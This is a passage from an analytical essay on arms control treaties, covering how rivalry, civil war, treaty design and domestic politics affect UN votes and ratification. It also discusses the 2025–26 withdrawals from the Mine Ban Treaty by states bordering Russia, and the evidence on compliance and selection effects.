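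This is strong evidence, even though 91.8 percent of the votes favoured arms control, which left little room for differences. The average score was 0.939, which is 0.061 short of full support. At the pessimistic end of the interval, rivalry would widen that shortfall by less than 7 percent. Verdier's estimate for the NPT is on a different scale, but the two studies probably did not measure the same reluctance.

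Other parts of security exposure do affect votes. The table gives Risse's main estimates and converts each into the number of steps a state would move per hundred resolutions.

| Characteristic of the state | Change in score | Steps per 100 resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with any state | −0.001 (not significant) | 0.2 against arms control |
| Rivalry with a major power (lesser powers only) | −0.010 | 2 against |
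| Civil war (resolutions on conventional weapons only) | +0.008 | 1.6 in favour |
| NATO membership | −0.012 | 2.4 against |
| Possession of nuclear weapons | −0.057 | 11.4 against |

Having nuclear weapons gives a state a stake in the restricted capability, and NATO membership makes it depend on allies who have that capability. Both predict votes better than rivalry does. But a state may have built nuclear weapons or joined NATO because it had a dangerous rival, in which case a model that controls for them removes part of the rivalry's effect. Risse acknowledges this risk and still found no effect of rivalry after adding and dropping various control variables, so the choice of controls probably doesn't fully explain the missing effect.

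### Why a state might vote yes and ratify late

Risse argues that the effect is missing because a rival raises both the drawbacks and the benefits of arms control, and the two cancel out. In the rule for one state's decision, this happens when pR is close to C. Risse accepts that the votes would look the same if rivalry had nothing to do with support for arms control, so the average result can't show which explanation is right.

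Cancelling out also doesn't explain why the same states are slow to ratify. If a rival increased a treaty's drawbacks and benefits equally, the speed of ratification shouldn't change. Threats may affect votes and ratification differently because a yes vote supports restraint by everyone, including the rival, while ratification commits only the state that ratifies, and the rival may never follow. A threatened government could therefore sincerely want a treaty but be afraid to join before its rival does.

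That would reconcile the two projects, but it is an inference. Testing it would require matching each state's votes on a particular treaty with the date it ratified. If the inference is right, states with rivals should vote for the treaty as often as other states but ratify it later, especially while the rival has not joined. The test could start with the yearly resolutions on the TPNW.

At least two other explanations could reconcile the findings. Onderco and Vignoli's data begin in 1976 and Risse's in 1994, so Cold War rivalries may account for some of the delay. Splitting the ratification data at the end of the Cold War would show whether they do. Many of the votes also concern measures that require nothing of most states. A government with a dangerous neighbour, for example, has no reason to oppose a nuclear-free zone on another continent. Nearly a quarter of Risse's resolutions concern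 a single region or country, and these have an average score of 0.980, against 0.924 for the rest.

Scholars disagree about whether votes or ratification is the better measure. Risse prefers votes because ratification depends on many things besides a government's views, such as courts, legislatures and foreign pressure. Colombia, for example, pushed for a strong Arms Trade Treaty and signed it, but had not ratified it by 2022. Its government had given priority to peace talks, and its Constitutional Court had rejected the first attempt on procedural grounds. A study of ratification also covers only the treaties that negotiators finished, so it misses the opposition that stopped the others.

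Finke and Risse (2024), in *Multidimensional conflicts over disarmament and international security*, point out that voting records don't show what happened while governments were negotiating the text. A state can weaken a resolution in private and then vote for it. Finke and Risse instead analysed 13,773 speeches in the General Assembly's disarmament committee between 1993 and 2019, and found two separate disputes. On conventional weapons, states differ over whether to stress harm to civilians or security. On nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, they differ over whether to defend or challenge the existing order. A single score for "support" averages over both disputes, so it may hide the effect of threats that raise a state's support on one kind of weapon and lower it on another.

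Forecasters need to consider a state's ordinary rivals when predicting whether it will soon be bound by a treaty, but can nearly ignore them when predicting whether it will vote for a resolution.

### When the rival is a major power

Risse's null result averages very different rivalries, such as Iran's with the United States and Sudan's with South Sudan. Risse then separates out rivalries with seven major powers: Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United States. A lesser power with one of these as a rival scored 0.010 lower, and this finding held in all of Risse's checks. Rivalries between lesser powers still had almost no effect.

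Among the major powers, a rivalry with another major power made no statistically significant difference. But with only seven such states, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out an effect in either direction. The contrast between major and lesser powers was also no longer statistically significant in some of the checks.

According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, the published version draws the same conclusion and explains it by the major powers' ability to shape agreements in their own favour. Risse found some support for this explanation, because major powers with weaker rivals were more supportive of arms control, by about 0.03, as we would expect if they could shape the terms in their favour. Risse warns against making too much of this result, since it again depends on seven states.

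A simpler explanation is that major powers are more frightening than other rivals. Risse argues that nuclear-armed rivals should then have the largest effect, but the contrast between strong and weak states was smaller when the model used nuclear-armed states instead of major powers. This is a weak test because five of the seven major powers have nuclear weapons, so the two lists largely overlap. The comparison therefore depends on the rivals of Germany and Japan, the two major powers without nuclear weapons, and the rivals of India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but are not major powers.

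Politics could also produce the pattern. Governments hostile to Washington, such as Iran's and North Korea's, may vote against texts they see as American or Western projects, regardless of how the texts would affect their armed forces. Support for arms control seems to depend on who proposes it. The Peace Research Center Prague describes another study by Risse in which democracies backed limits on conventional weapons no matter who led the effort, but backed limits on nuclear weapons only if democracies led it.

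So the evidence supports a link between major-power rivals and lower support, but the reason for it is unclear. The effect is also small, at −0.010, or two steps in a hundred resolutions. The American average was 0.742 under George W. Bush and 0.843 under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, a difference ten times as large.

### Enemies inside the country

A civil war is a security threat too, but it seems to have the opposite effect. *Civil war and state support for conventional arms control* (Risse 2025) found that states in civil wars were more supportive of limits on conventional weapons. In the dissertation the effect is +0.008, or about three extra steps across 193 resolutions. It disappears for other weapons, which makes sense because nuclear missiles are hardly ever used in civil wars. In the Middle East, though, states in civil wars were less supportive of limits on conventional weapons.

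Risse also read 446 speeches on conventional arms by governments that were fighting civil wars. In 122 of them, the speaker used the war to justify the government's position. Of these 122, 116 mentioned a benefit of arms control, such as keeping weapons from rebels or protecting civilians, and only 29 mentioned a cost. Sri Lanka, for example, complained in 1996 that a halt to exports of landmines had "cut off the supplies to Government forces".

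The speeches are weaker evidence than the votes because governments choose when to speak and want to sound humane. India gave 73 of the 446 speeches, and eight of the 35 countries with civil wars gave none.

Risse has explained the finding in two different ways. The dissertation argues that arms control restricts rebels less than it restricts governments, but that governments support it anyway because fewer weapons mean a shorter and less destructive war. The 2025 article argues that states design these agreements to restrict mainly rebels. The positive coefficient fits both explanations, so the regression can't be used to tell which is right. Both explanations also fit Afghanistan's decision to join the bans on mines and cluster munitions during an insurgency.

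Forecasters should measure each kind of threat separately, because a single "threat" variable would hide their different effects. A hostile major power lowers support a little, a civil war raises it a little for some weapons, and an ordinary rival barely changes it.

### Do strict treaties put states off?

The terms of a treaty may matter as much as the dangers its members face. In Onderco and Vignoli's data, strong obligations discouraged states from joining, while precise rules and delegation to outside bodies encouraged it.

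The result differs for environmental treaties. Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, studied 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. The UN climate convention counts as soft because it has only a disputes procedure. The Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets under that convention, has all three. A hard treaty cut the odds that a state would ratify in a given year by almost 24 percent.

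Precision and monitoring thus seem to make states more likely to join disarmament treaties and less likely to join environmental ones. Spilker and Koubi give a reason to expect some difference, which is that a state can't sensibly punish a polluter by polluting more, so an environmental treaty has to rely on its own provisions to restrain members. They expect their results to apply less where states can retaliate in kind, as they can by rearming. A simpler reason follows from the rule for one state's decision. Inspectors make it more likely that a rival is complying, which matters far more to a state giving up weapons than to one reducing its sulphur emissions.

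I would not lean heavily on either reason.

Only about twenty arms control treaties are open to every state, so even a study with thousands of observations compares very few designs. The Chemical Weapons Convention has both a strong inspectorate and nearly universal membership, but its members had little use for chemical weapons. A few treaties like this could make inspection look more attractive to states than it is.

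A third analysis found no effect of treaty design. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, examined the "ratification gap", the share of a treaty's signatories that have not ratified it, across 128 arms control agreements. They compared the gap with the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. Agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, which doesn't suggest that inspections deter signatories from ratifying.

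One team did this analysis in two days at an online research sprint in April 2026, where the Alva Myrdal Centre gave more than 20 teams its data to work with. That was enough time to look for simple correlations, but not to check the records of 128 agreements or to separate the effect of a treaty's design from that of its subject. Some counts differ from current UN records. The data include 33 states that signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, while the UN lists 25. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran has a gap of 100 percent because its negotiators never meant anyone to ratify it.

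The measure is a bigger problem than the format, because the gap between signature and ratification leaves out every state that never signed. A treaty so strict that only ten states signed it would have a gap of zero if all ten ratified. Strict terms could therefore keep many states away without showing up in the results. The write-up also omits how large an effect the data could rule out, which Risse reported for rivalry. The finding is a reason to doubt that design strongly affects the step from signature to ratification, but it does not contradict Onderco and Vignoli or Spilker and Koubi, who measured something else.

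Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that strict rules could matter more for AI, because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules. Their suggestion concerns firms rather than states, but a government that feared losing its AI companies might refuse a strict treaty for economic reasons, even if it felt safe.

### Politics and law at home

When neither rivals nor treaty design explains why a signatory fails to ratify, domestic politics seems the likely reason. Andersson Sundén and colleagues base this conclusion on earlier research and individual cases, not on their own data. Their main example is the United States, where a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and in 2019 President Trump announced that the country would abandon the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had signed but never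 ratified.

Spilker and Koubi tested whether legislative approval rules affect ratification, though only for environmental treaties. Requiring a simple majority in the legislature had no detectable effect. Requiring a supermajority cut the odds of ratification by about a third, and the effect was not due to the United States alone. A state that needed only a simple majority to approve a soft treaty was more than twice as likely to ratify as one that needed a supermajority to approve a hard treaty. Constitutions are public and seldom change, so a forecaster can use these rules before a treaty opens.

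Legal tradition may also matter a little. Across 171 countries and nineteen arms control treaties, states with civil law, which relies on written codes, have ratified about 9 percent more treaties than states with common law, in which judges' past decisions also make law. One explanation is that a treaty fits more easily into a code than into a body of case law. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference appeared only after researchers separated out Islamic and mixed legal systems, and it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

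Security concerns can also delay treaties unrelated to weapons, such as human rights conventions. A survival analysis of 243 treaties in Israel found that ratification became less likely once officials who were not security experts began to describe a treaty as a security risk, even after controlling for objective security concerns. Israel faces unusually serious threats and has long distrusted international bodies, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. But the finding suggests that two states with the same enemies could treat the same agreement differently, depending on whether their officials see it as a security matter.

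## Which members leave when danger grows?

Before March 2025, no state had left the Convention on Cluster Munitions or the Mine Ban Treaty. Within a year, Lithuania had left both, and Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had left the Mine Ban Treaty. All five border Russia. These exits are better evidence of the effect of threat than a comparison between countries, because each state decided twice about the same weapon, first in a safer period and then in a more dangerous one. Its geography and legal tradition stayed the same.

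### From Lithuania's first exit to Ukraine's suspension

In July 2024 the Lithuanian parliament voted to leave the cluster munition ban by 103 votes to 1, with four abstentions, according to Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*. The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that such conventions matter when every country follows them, and Russia does not. He also complained that Lithuania could not allow transfers of the weapons to allies outside the convention, according to Ukrinform's *Lithuania pulls from convention banning cluster munitions*. The United States, Lithuania's main protector, is one of those allies, so Lithuania had a second reason to leave: its dependence on the United States. The exit took effect on 6 March 2025. No other member had followed by September 2026, according to Mines Action Canada (2026).

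Next, on 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the mine ban treaty (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Two weeks later, Finland said it also planned to withdraw. Latvia's parliament approved withdrawal on 16 April by 66 votes to 14, and the three Baltic states gave formal notice together on 27 June.

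Poland was the last of the five to leave, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). No other state seems to have left since, and none of the five has returned. The treaty had 166 members in late 2025. Subtracting the five and adding Lebanon gives 162, which Global Rift still reported in December 2026.

Ukraine also wanted to leave the treaty but could not. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point remains a member until the conflict ends. Parliament therefore voted to suspend the treaty until Russia's aggression stops. According to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*, 299 of the 334 legislators present voted in favour, and hardly anyone in Ukraine objected afterwards.

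Ukraine's notice to the United Nations cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties but doesn't name an article. That convention lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, and parties to a weapons treaty would expect war. Human Rights Watch (2025) similarly objects that negotiators designed the mine ban to apply during armed conflict. The other members rejected the suspension in December 2025, and Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* lists Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among those that filed formal objections.

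Because of the rule on armed conflict, a government that thinks it will need mines has to leave while it is still at peace. Lawful exits will therefore come from states that fear a war rather than from states already fighting one, and a forecaster who looked for likely leavers among the members at war would have searched the wrong group.

### The members that border Russia or Belarus

Eight members of the mine ban had a land border with Russia or Belarus at the start of 2025.

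| Member | Borders | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Russia | Left, 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Russia and Belarus | Left, 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Russia and Belarus | Left, 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Russia | Left, 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Russia and Belarus | Left, 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | Russia and Belarus | Declared a suspension from 17 July 2025 |
| Norway | Russia | Stayed |
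| Belarus | Russia | Stayed |

Five of the eight left and a sixth tried to suspend its membership. None of the other 158 members left or tried to suspend, so danger from Russia very likely had something to do with the exits.

The governments' own explanations support this. In 2025 the United Nations circulated notices of withdrawal titled *Estonia*, *Latvia*, *Lithuania*, *Finland* and *Poland*, after the states that sent them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania each say their security has deteriorated since they joined (in 2004, 2005 and 2003 respectively). In the shortest notice, Finland cites only the need to prepare for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare" and does not mention Russia. Poland objected that hostile states could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint".

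Poland's complaint fits the rule for one state's decision, because its rival was never likely to comply and the threat grew. Exits can have other causes, such as a fall in p, the chance that the rival complies. When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, it accused Russia of having built a missile that the treaty banned.

Belarus is an exception that is easy to explain, because Russia protects it and the war did not give it the same reason to fear Russia. But three of its neighbours are now free to lay mines, so Belarus has less to gain from its own restraint than it had in 2024. If it leaves too, earlier exits will have begun to cause new ones.

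### Why Norway stayed

Like the five, Norway borders Russia, so a model that scored threat by borders would have rated it likely to leave. Norway chose to stay. Fouche of Reuters reported in April 2025 that its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, wanted to keep a worldwide stigma against a weapon that goes on maiming people after a war. Eide had argued earlier, in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Foreign Minister Eide on Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania, and Poland* (2025), that mines "have no place in modern warfare". According to UNN's *Norway does not plan to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention*, Norway also pointed to its modern defence system.

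The last reason isn't enough by itself, because Finland has modern forces too. Geography probably explains more. Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the thinly populated Arctic, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Bae's measure of threat, the length of a state's hostile borders, would have ranked Norway as the least exposed of the six NATO members in the table.

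Norway would also lose more politically by leaving. Governments adopted the text of the mine ban in Oslo, Norway led the talks on cluster munitions, and Norwegian People's Aid has cleared mines for decades. In Lithuania, by contrast, the Lieber Institute's *When Security Prevails* found no active organizations working on weapons, and human rights groups kept quiet when parliament left the cluster munition ban. This difference belongs in N, the rule's term for the political benefit of membership. With the earlier invented figures, raising N from 4 to 10 changes the result at high threat from −5 to 3 × (1 − 4) + 10 = +1, so the state stays. But I could explain any state's choice by picking a suitable N, so the comparison only suggests that campaigns can keep a threatened member from leaving.

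Some Norwegians disagree with their government. In November 2025 the Conservative Party's youth wing, Unge Høyre, passed a resolution, *Norge bør trekke seg fra Ottawakonvensjonen* (2025), calling for Norway to leave the Ottawa Convention. The resolution notes that Norway, like the five departing states, borders Russia.

### Could anyone have forecast the exits before 2022?

A model fitted to the mine ban's record up to 2021 would have had no exits to learn from. Ichikawa (2025), in *Statement by the 22MSP President*, confirmed that the Baltic withdrawals were the first in the treaty's history. Between 1999 and the end of 2021, its members had accumulated roughly 3,400 years of membership. If each member had a chance q of leaving in any year, the probability of seeing no exits in that time would be

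(1 − q)^3400

This falls to 5 percent when q is about 0.0009. Even a cautious forecaster who used that upper value of q would have expected 0.7 exits among 164 members in the five years from 2022 to 2026, but there were five.

A model of who joins would not have helped much either, since its data on each state usually end once the state is a member. Studying exits requires a second model that starts when a state joins and has one row of data for each year of membership, with exposure measured again each year. Finland would then appear as a fairly safe state in 2012 and an endangered one in 2022.

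An updated measure of security exposure would have to include a neighbour's attacks on other countries. Russia's attack on Ukraine did not move Finland's border and might barely raise the count of Finland's own disputes, so a measure based only on those might hardly change. Military spending or opinion polls might also work, since they change as governments and voters become more afraid.

The alliance variable, which was associated with signing the mine ban in Bae's study, would have misled a forecaster about these departures. Finland came under the American nuclear umbrella when it joined NATO in April 2023, yet it left the mine ban less than three years later. The other four states that left were already in NATO. The alliance may have reduced their fear somewhat, but they still considered mines necessary.

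One useful clue was refusal to join the cluster munition ban, which six of the eight neighbours (Belarus, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Poland and Ukraine) had not joined. A government that keeps cluster munitions as an option is already planning for a large land war and is willing to accept criticism. In 2021 a forecaster could have named these six as the members most likely to leave if Russia became more dangerous. Four of them left, Ukraine suspended its participation, and Belarus stayed. The forecast would have missed Lithuania, at least until it left the cluster munition ban. This pattern is much easier to spot now than it would have been in 2021, so it needs testing on another treaty.

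Even this forecast would have got the timing wrong, because the four ministers made their recommendation more than three years after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They may have needed time to study the fighting. They may also have become less sure of American help by early 2025. None of the five notices mentions the United States, but allies would be unlikely to put such a doubt in writing.

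### Why did they leave together?

States that face the same danger may leave at about the same time without influencing one another. They may also copy each other, or agree on a plan. Each of these would produce a cluster of exits in one region.

There is direct evidence that these states planned to leave together. The four ministers issued a joint statement, and Latvia intended from the start to leave alongside its neighbours, according to Perepechko in *The Latvian Parliament supported the countryʼs withdrawal from the Convention*. Lithuania told the UN that it had consulted "regional partners". Leaving together makes sense if the main drawback is criticism, because campaigners and other governments have to divide their attention among five states. Coordination may also explain part of the delay, if each government was waiting for the others.

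Pure imitation is a less well-supported explanation. If exits spread by example, some members with no Russian border should have followed, and none has. Norway warned other members in June 2025 about "potential knock-on effects", but as of December 2026 only states that share the danger had left. It is still unclear whether Finland would have left alone. Its announcement came two weeks after that of the other four, which is too short a gap for a whole policy review, but their decision could still have been the deciding factor.

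The main statistical study of exit does find contagion. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas collected about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organizations since 1945. They found that states were more likely to withdraw when other states had already done so, when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when fewer of the members were democracies, and that nationalism was not the main driver.

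Their contagion result has the same problem as Mathy's measure of regional pressure, since one state's exit may predict another's only because both have the same reason to leave. Organizations also differ from weapons bans, because a state that quits an organization gives up a seat and saves its dues, while a state that quits the mine ban regains a weapon. I still expect the finding on preferences to apply to weapons bans, since by 2025 the Baltic governments saw the military value of mines very differently from most other members.

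In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the international law scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 exits from multilateral treaties since 1945. He treats an exit clause as insurance, because governments unsure about the future will join more readily if they know they can leave. If he is right, an easy exit raises early membership but makes it a poorer guide to who will still be a member in twenty years. Finland and the Baltic states may have accepted the mine ban partly because they could withdraw later.

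### North Korea's exit from the NPT

North Korea also blamed a threat when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the order of events was different. It had joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. After they demanded access to two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw. It suspended the withdrawal that June, one day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. In January 2003, during a dispute over a suspected uranium programme, it announced its withdrawal again and argued that it had to give only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

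Latvia had destroyed its last stocks of antipersonnel mines by 2010, and it left the Mine Ban Treaty so it could acquire new ones. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to escape inspections of a nuclear programme it already had, and it used the threat of leaving to win concessions. Rising danger would have been a reasonable warning sign for Latvia's exit, but a quarrel with inspectors was the better sign for North Korea's.

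### The case against leaving, and the reply

Opponents of the withdrawals mostly accept that the five states have good reason to fear Russia. MAG acknowledged their "legitimate fears" on the day the Baltic exits took effect. But Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the states are putting civilians at risk for many years. According to Landmine Monitor figures reported by Global Rift, mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, at least 84 percent of them civilians.

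Brigadier General Ziad Rizkallah of the Lebanese army makes the military version of this argument. Rizkallah (2026) writes that an army can't confine mines to military use, and that a minefield laid for defence later keeps the country's own people off their land. Clearing the Falkland Islands took forty years. Lebanon joined during a war partly because it hoped membership would bring steadier foreign help with clearance. After Lithuania left the cluster munition ban, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Reneging on cluster munitions ban endangers civilian lives and erodes IHL* warned more broadly that leaving any treaty of this kind weakens the laws of war.

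The departing governments reply that they remain bound by those laws. Lithuania promised to fence and mark its minefields, record where the mines are and start clearing them once the fighting stops. It also remains a party to the 1996 rules on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It pointed out that Ukraine's membership had not stopped Russia from laying mines there.

Lithuania is right that its own restraint would not restrain Russia, but that doesn't mean its mines would stop a Russian army. The Mine Ban Treaty never prohibited antivehicle mines, so the five could already have blocked tanks with those. They gain only the extra effect of antipersonnel mines, which make it slower and more dangerous for soldiers to clear a path through a minefield. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all describe the benefit as what these mines add in combination with other weapons. The Red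 Cross's study of 26 earlier conflicts suggests this benefit is small. Russian minefields did slow Ukraine's offensive in 2023, but they contained both kinds of mine, so the delay alone doesn't show how much the antipersonnel mines contributed.

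## Do states that join keep their promises?

A member that no longer wants a treaty's limits can leave, as Finland did, or stay and break them. Few members of arms treaties seem to break the limits. That alone doesn't show that the treaties work, because the states that join may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway, which researchers call the selection effect. For example, a state that never wanted a weapon will easily keep a promise not to build it.

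### How a useless treaty can look effective

Suppose there are 200 states (all numbers here are invented). Half have little interest in a certain weapon, and 90 percent of these will do without it whether or not a treaty exists. The other half are ambitious, and only 40 percent of them will do without it. A treaty then bans the weapon but changes no state's behaviour. Eighty of the uninterested states and 20 of the ambitious ones join.

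| | Uninterested states | Ambitious states | Total without the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 72 of 80 do without it | 8 of 20 do without it | 80 of 100 |
| Non-members | 18 of 20 do without it | 32 of 80 do without it | 50 of 100 |

The compliance rate is 80 percent for members and 50 percent for non-members, even though the treaty has no effect. If researchers knew which states wanted the forbidden weapon, they could compare members with non-members among those states alone, and the gap would disappear. But governments that want such a weapon usually hide their ambition.

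Selection can also conceal a real effect. Suppose the great powers press all 100 ambitious states into joining, and inspections raise the share that forgo the weapon from 40 to 60 percent. Half of the uninterested states do not bother to join. Then 70 percent of members forgo the weapon, compared with 90 percent of non-members, so the treaty looks harmful even though it has restrained 20 states.

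### Are the demands too small to test anyone?

In the early 1990s several scholars, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, argued that states generally keep their treaties and that punishment has little effect on whether they do. In their view, states that fall short usually do so because of vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or economic or social upheaval, so it makes more sense to help them than to punish them.

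In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance with treaties was good but disputed that this showed enforcement was unnecessary. They imagined a school orchestra that makes no more mistakes after losing most of its rehearsals. The rehearsals may have been useless, or the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. Governments may likewise comply because they choose commitments they can easily keep, since they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

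On this view, the key factor is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with two states that each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Each gains if both cut their tariffs, but gains more if it cheats while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only deterrent is the threat to return to high tariffs for a while. Threatening two periods of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent. Good compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how states would treat a deep one.

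Several arms agreements fit this argument. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers while the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more, and its members cheated much more. Japan and Italy, for example, built cruisers about 20 percent larger than they announced.

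The INF Treaty and the first START treaty are harder to fit to this argument, because both made deep cuts with little provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so fast that its old arms programme is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That may be true, but the same reasoning could be used to classify almost any deep treaty that states obey as shallow.

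*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) examines 29 agreements between European rivals since 1918. Only seven changed the existing military balance or front line, while the other 22 mostly recorded what the stronger side already had.

Depth also differs between members of the same treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention required a lot of Russia and the United States but almost nothing of most other members. A compliance rate that weights all members equally therefore mostly reflects states that had to do very little.

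### Screening or constraining?

The best-known attempt to measure the selection effect concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for trade and similar transactions. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that accepting it made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after allowing for economic conditions.

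In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) reanalyzed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories to Article VIII imposed restrictions in 26 percent of the years observed, compared with 76 percent for non-signatories. But much of the improvement came before governments signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent about four years before signing. The Fund usually waited until a government had removed most of its restrictions, then encouraged it to sign. Article VIII may therefore have screened for governments that were already behaving well instead of constraining those that signed.

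To separate the effect of signing from selection, von Stein modeled the decision to sign with one equation and the decision to impose restrictions with two, one for signatories and one for everyone else. The method allows for hidden causes that affect both decisions, such as a government's commitment to free markets. Among signatories, the correlation between the hidden causes of signing and of restricting was −0.53, so governments that were unusually keen to sign also tended to be unusually reluctant to restrict. With this correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a government lifted them and had almost no effect later. Selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect that the ordinary method found.

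Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. Only a government that intends to comply will ratify, but ratifying also gives it a reputation to lose when circumstances change. Some governments may have lifted restrictions early because they planned to sign, in which case the treaty caused the improvement. Von Stein had anticipated this last point and doubted it, because governments became more likely to restrict again after the year of signature, which would be odd if they were trying to build a reputation.

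The statistical part of the reply is stronger. Simmons and Hopkins reran the new model without its correction for hidden causes. If selection explained most of the drop from the original 27 points, removing the correction should have brought the estimate most of the way back. For governments in the first year after a restriction, it rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the difference came from other modeling choices, such as how each model handled the time since the last restriction.

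They then tried matching, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that had a similar record and similar economic conditions. Most of the 1,634 possible comparison cases were unusable because those countries had almost no chance of signing. Between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories could be matched. They estimated that signing reduced restrictions by 24.2 points in the following year, with a 95 percent interval of 3.9 to 43.1, which is wide enough to include 13. Matching also can't adjust for a motive that nobody has measured. So neither side established the size of the effect, though both found some constraint soon after a government liberalized.

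### Does the NPT reduce proliferation?

Bomb programmes are harder to study than currency restrictions, which are public, because they are usually secret and very few states have ever had one. This helps explain why earlier research on the NPT disagreed. In *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a review by the think tank CSIS, six of 13 statistical studies found less proliferation among members, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

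Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed the selection effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used the other treaties each state had joined to estimate its general willingness to join treaties, and used that to estimate its probability of ratifying the NPT. They then paired a member in a given year with a non-member that had a similar probability and similar other characteristics, and compared their behavior.

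The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and about five-sixths lower, at 1.14 percent, for members. This large difference remained after an attempt to compare members with similar non-members.

It is still unclear whether a state's general willingness to join treaties reflects how much it wants the bomb. India has ratified the conventions on chemical and biological weapons but refuses the NPT, more because of China and Pakistan than because of its attitude to treaties. CSIS points out that governments have good reason to hide a wish for the bomb, which makes it hard to control for. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite powerful to reverse their result. A weaker one could still explain part of it, so the NPT probably does restrain some members, but perhaps by less than five-sixths.

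Their result also fits the treaty's record. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects members' nuclear sites, has found six states in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Those six are about 3 percent of the members that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. No state has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021).

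The record includes only breaches that somebody discovered. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq did some of its secret nuclear work next to buildings that inspectors visited. Scholars have concentrated on the failure to punish violators, but *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that detection matters as well as enforcement. Better detection can make a treaty's record look worse at first, even though it makes cheating less attractive.

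Jeffrey Kaplow's work on joining stressed confidence in other members, and *Signing Away the Bomb* argues that this confidence also affects compliance. Years with few violations reassure members and make them less likely to cheat, while widespread cheating encourages more. Kaplow finds support for this in data on members' weapons programmes and in Japan's repeated debates about whether to build a bomb. However, the effect of reassurance is hard to separate from that of other changes that would also have made cheating rarer, such as the stricter inspections that followed the discoveries in Iraq. If Kaplow is right, one serious violation raises the risk of cheating among all members, and a forecaster who treats each state's compliance as independent will underestimate the chance of several breaches together.

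### Reciprocity and rivalry

In a 2007 article, the political scientist James Morrow studied how well states kept the laws of war during the twentieth century, comparing how each side in a war treated the other on matters such as prisoners, civilians and poison gas. Each side's conduct tended to follow its enemy's, and more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification by itself made a clearer difference among democracies than among other states. States complied best with the rules on chemical weapons, which commanders control tightly, and worst with those on the treatment of civilians, whom any soldier can harm.

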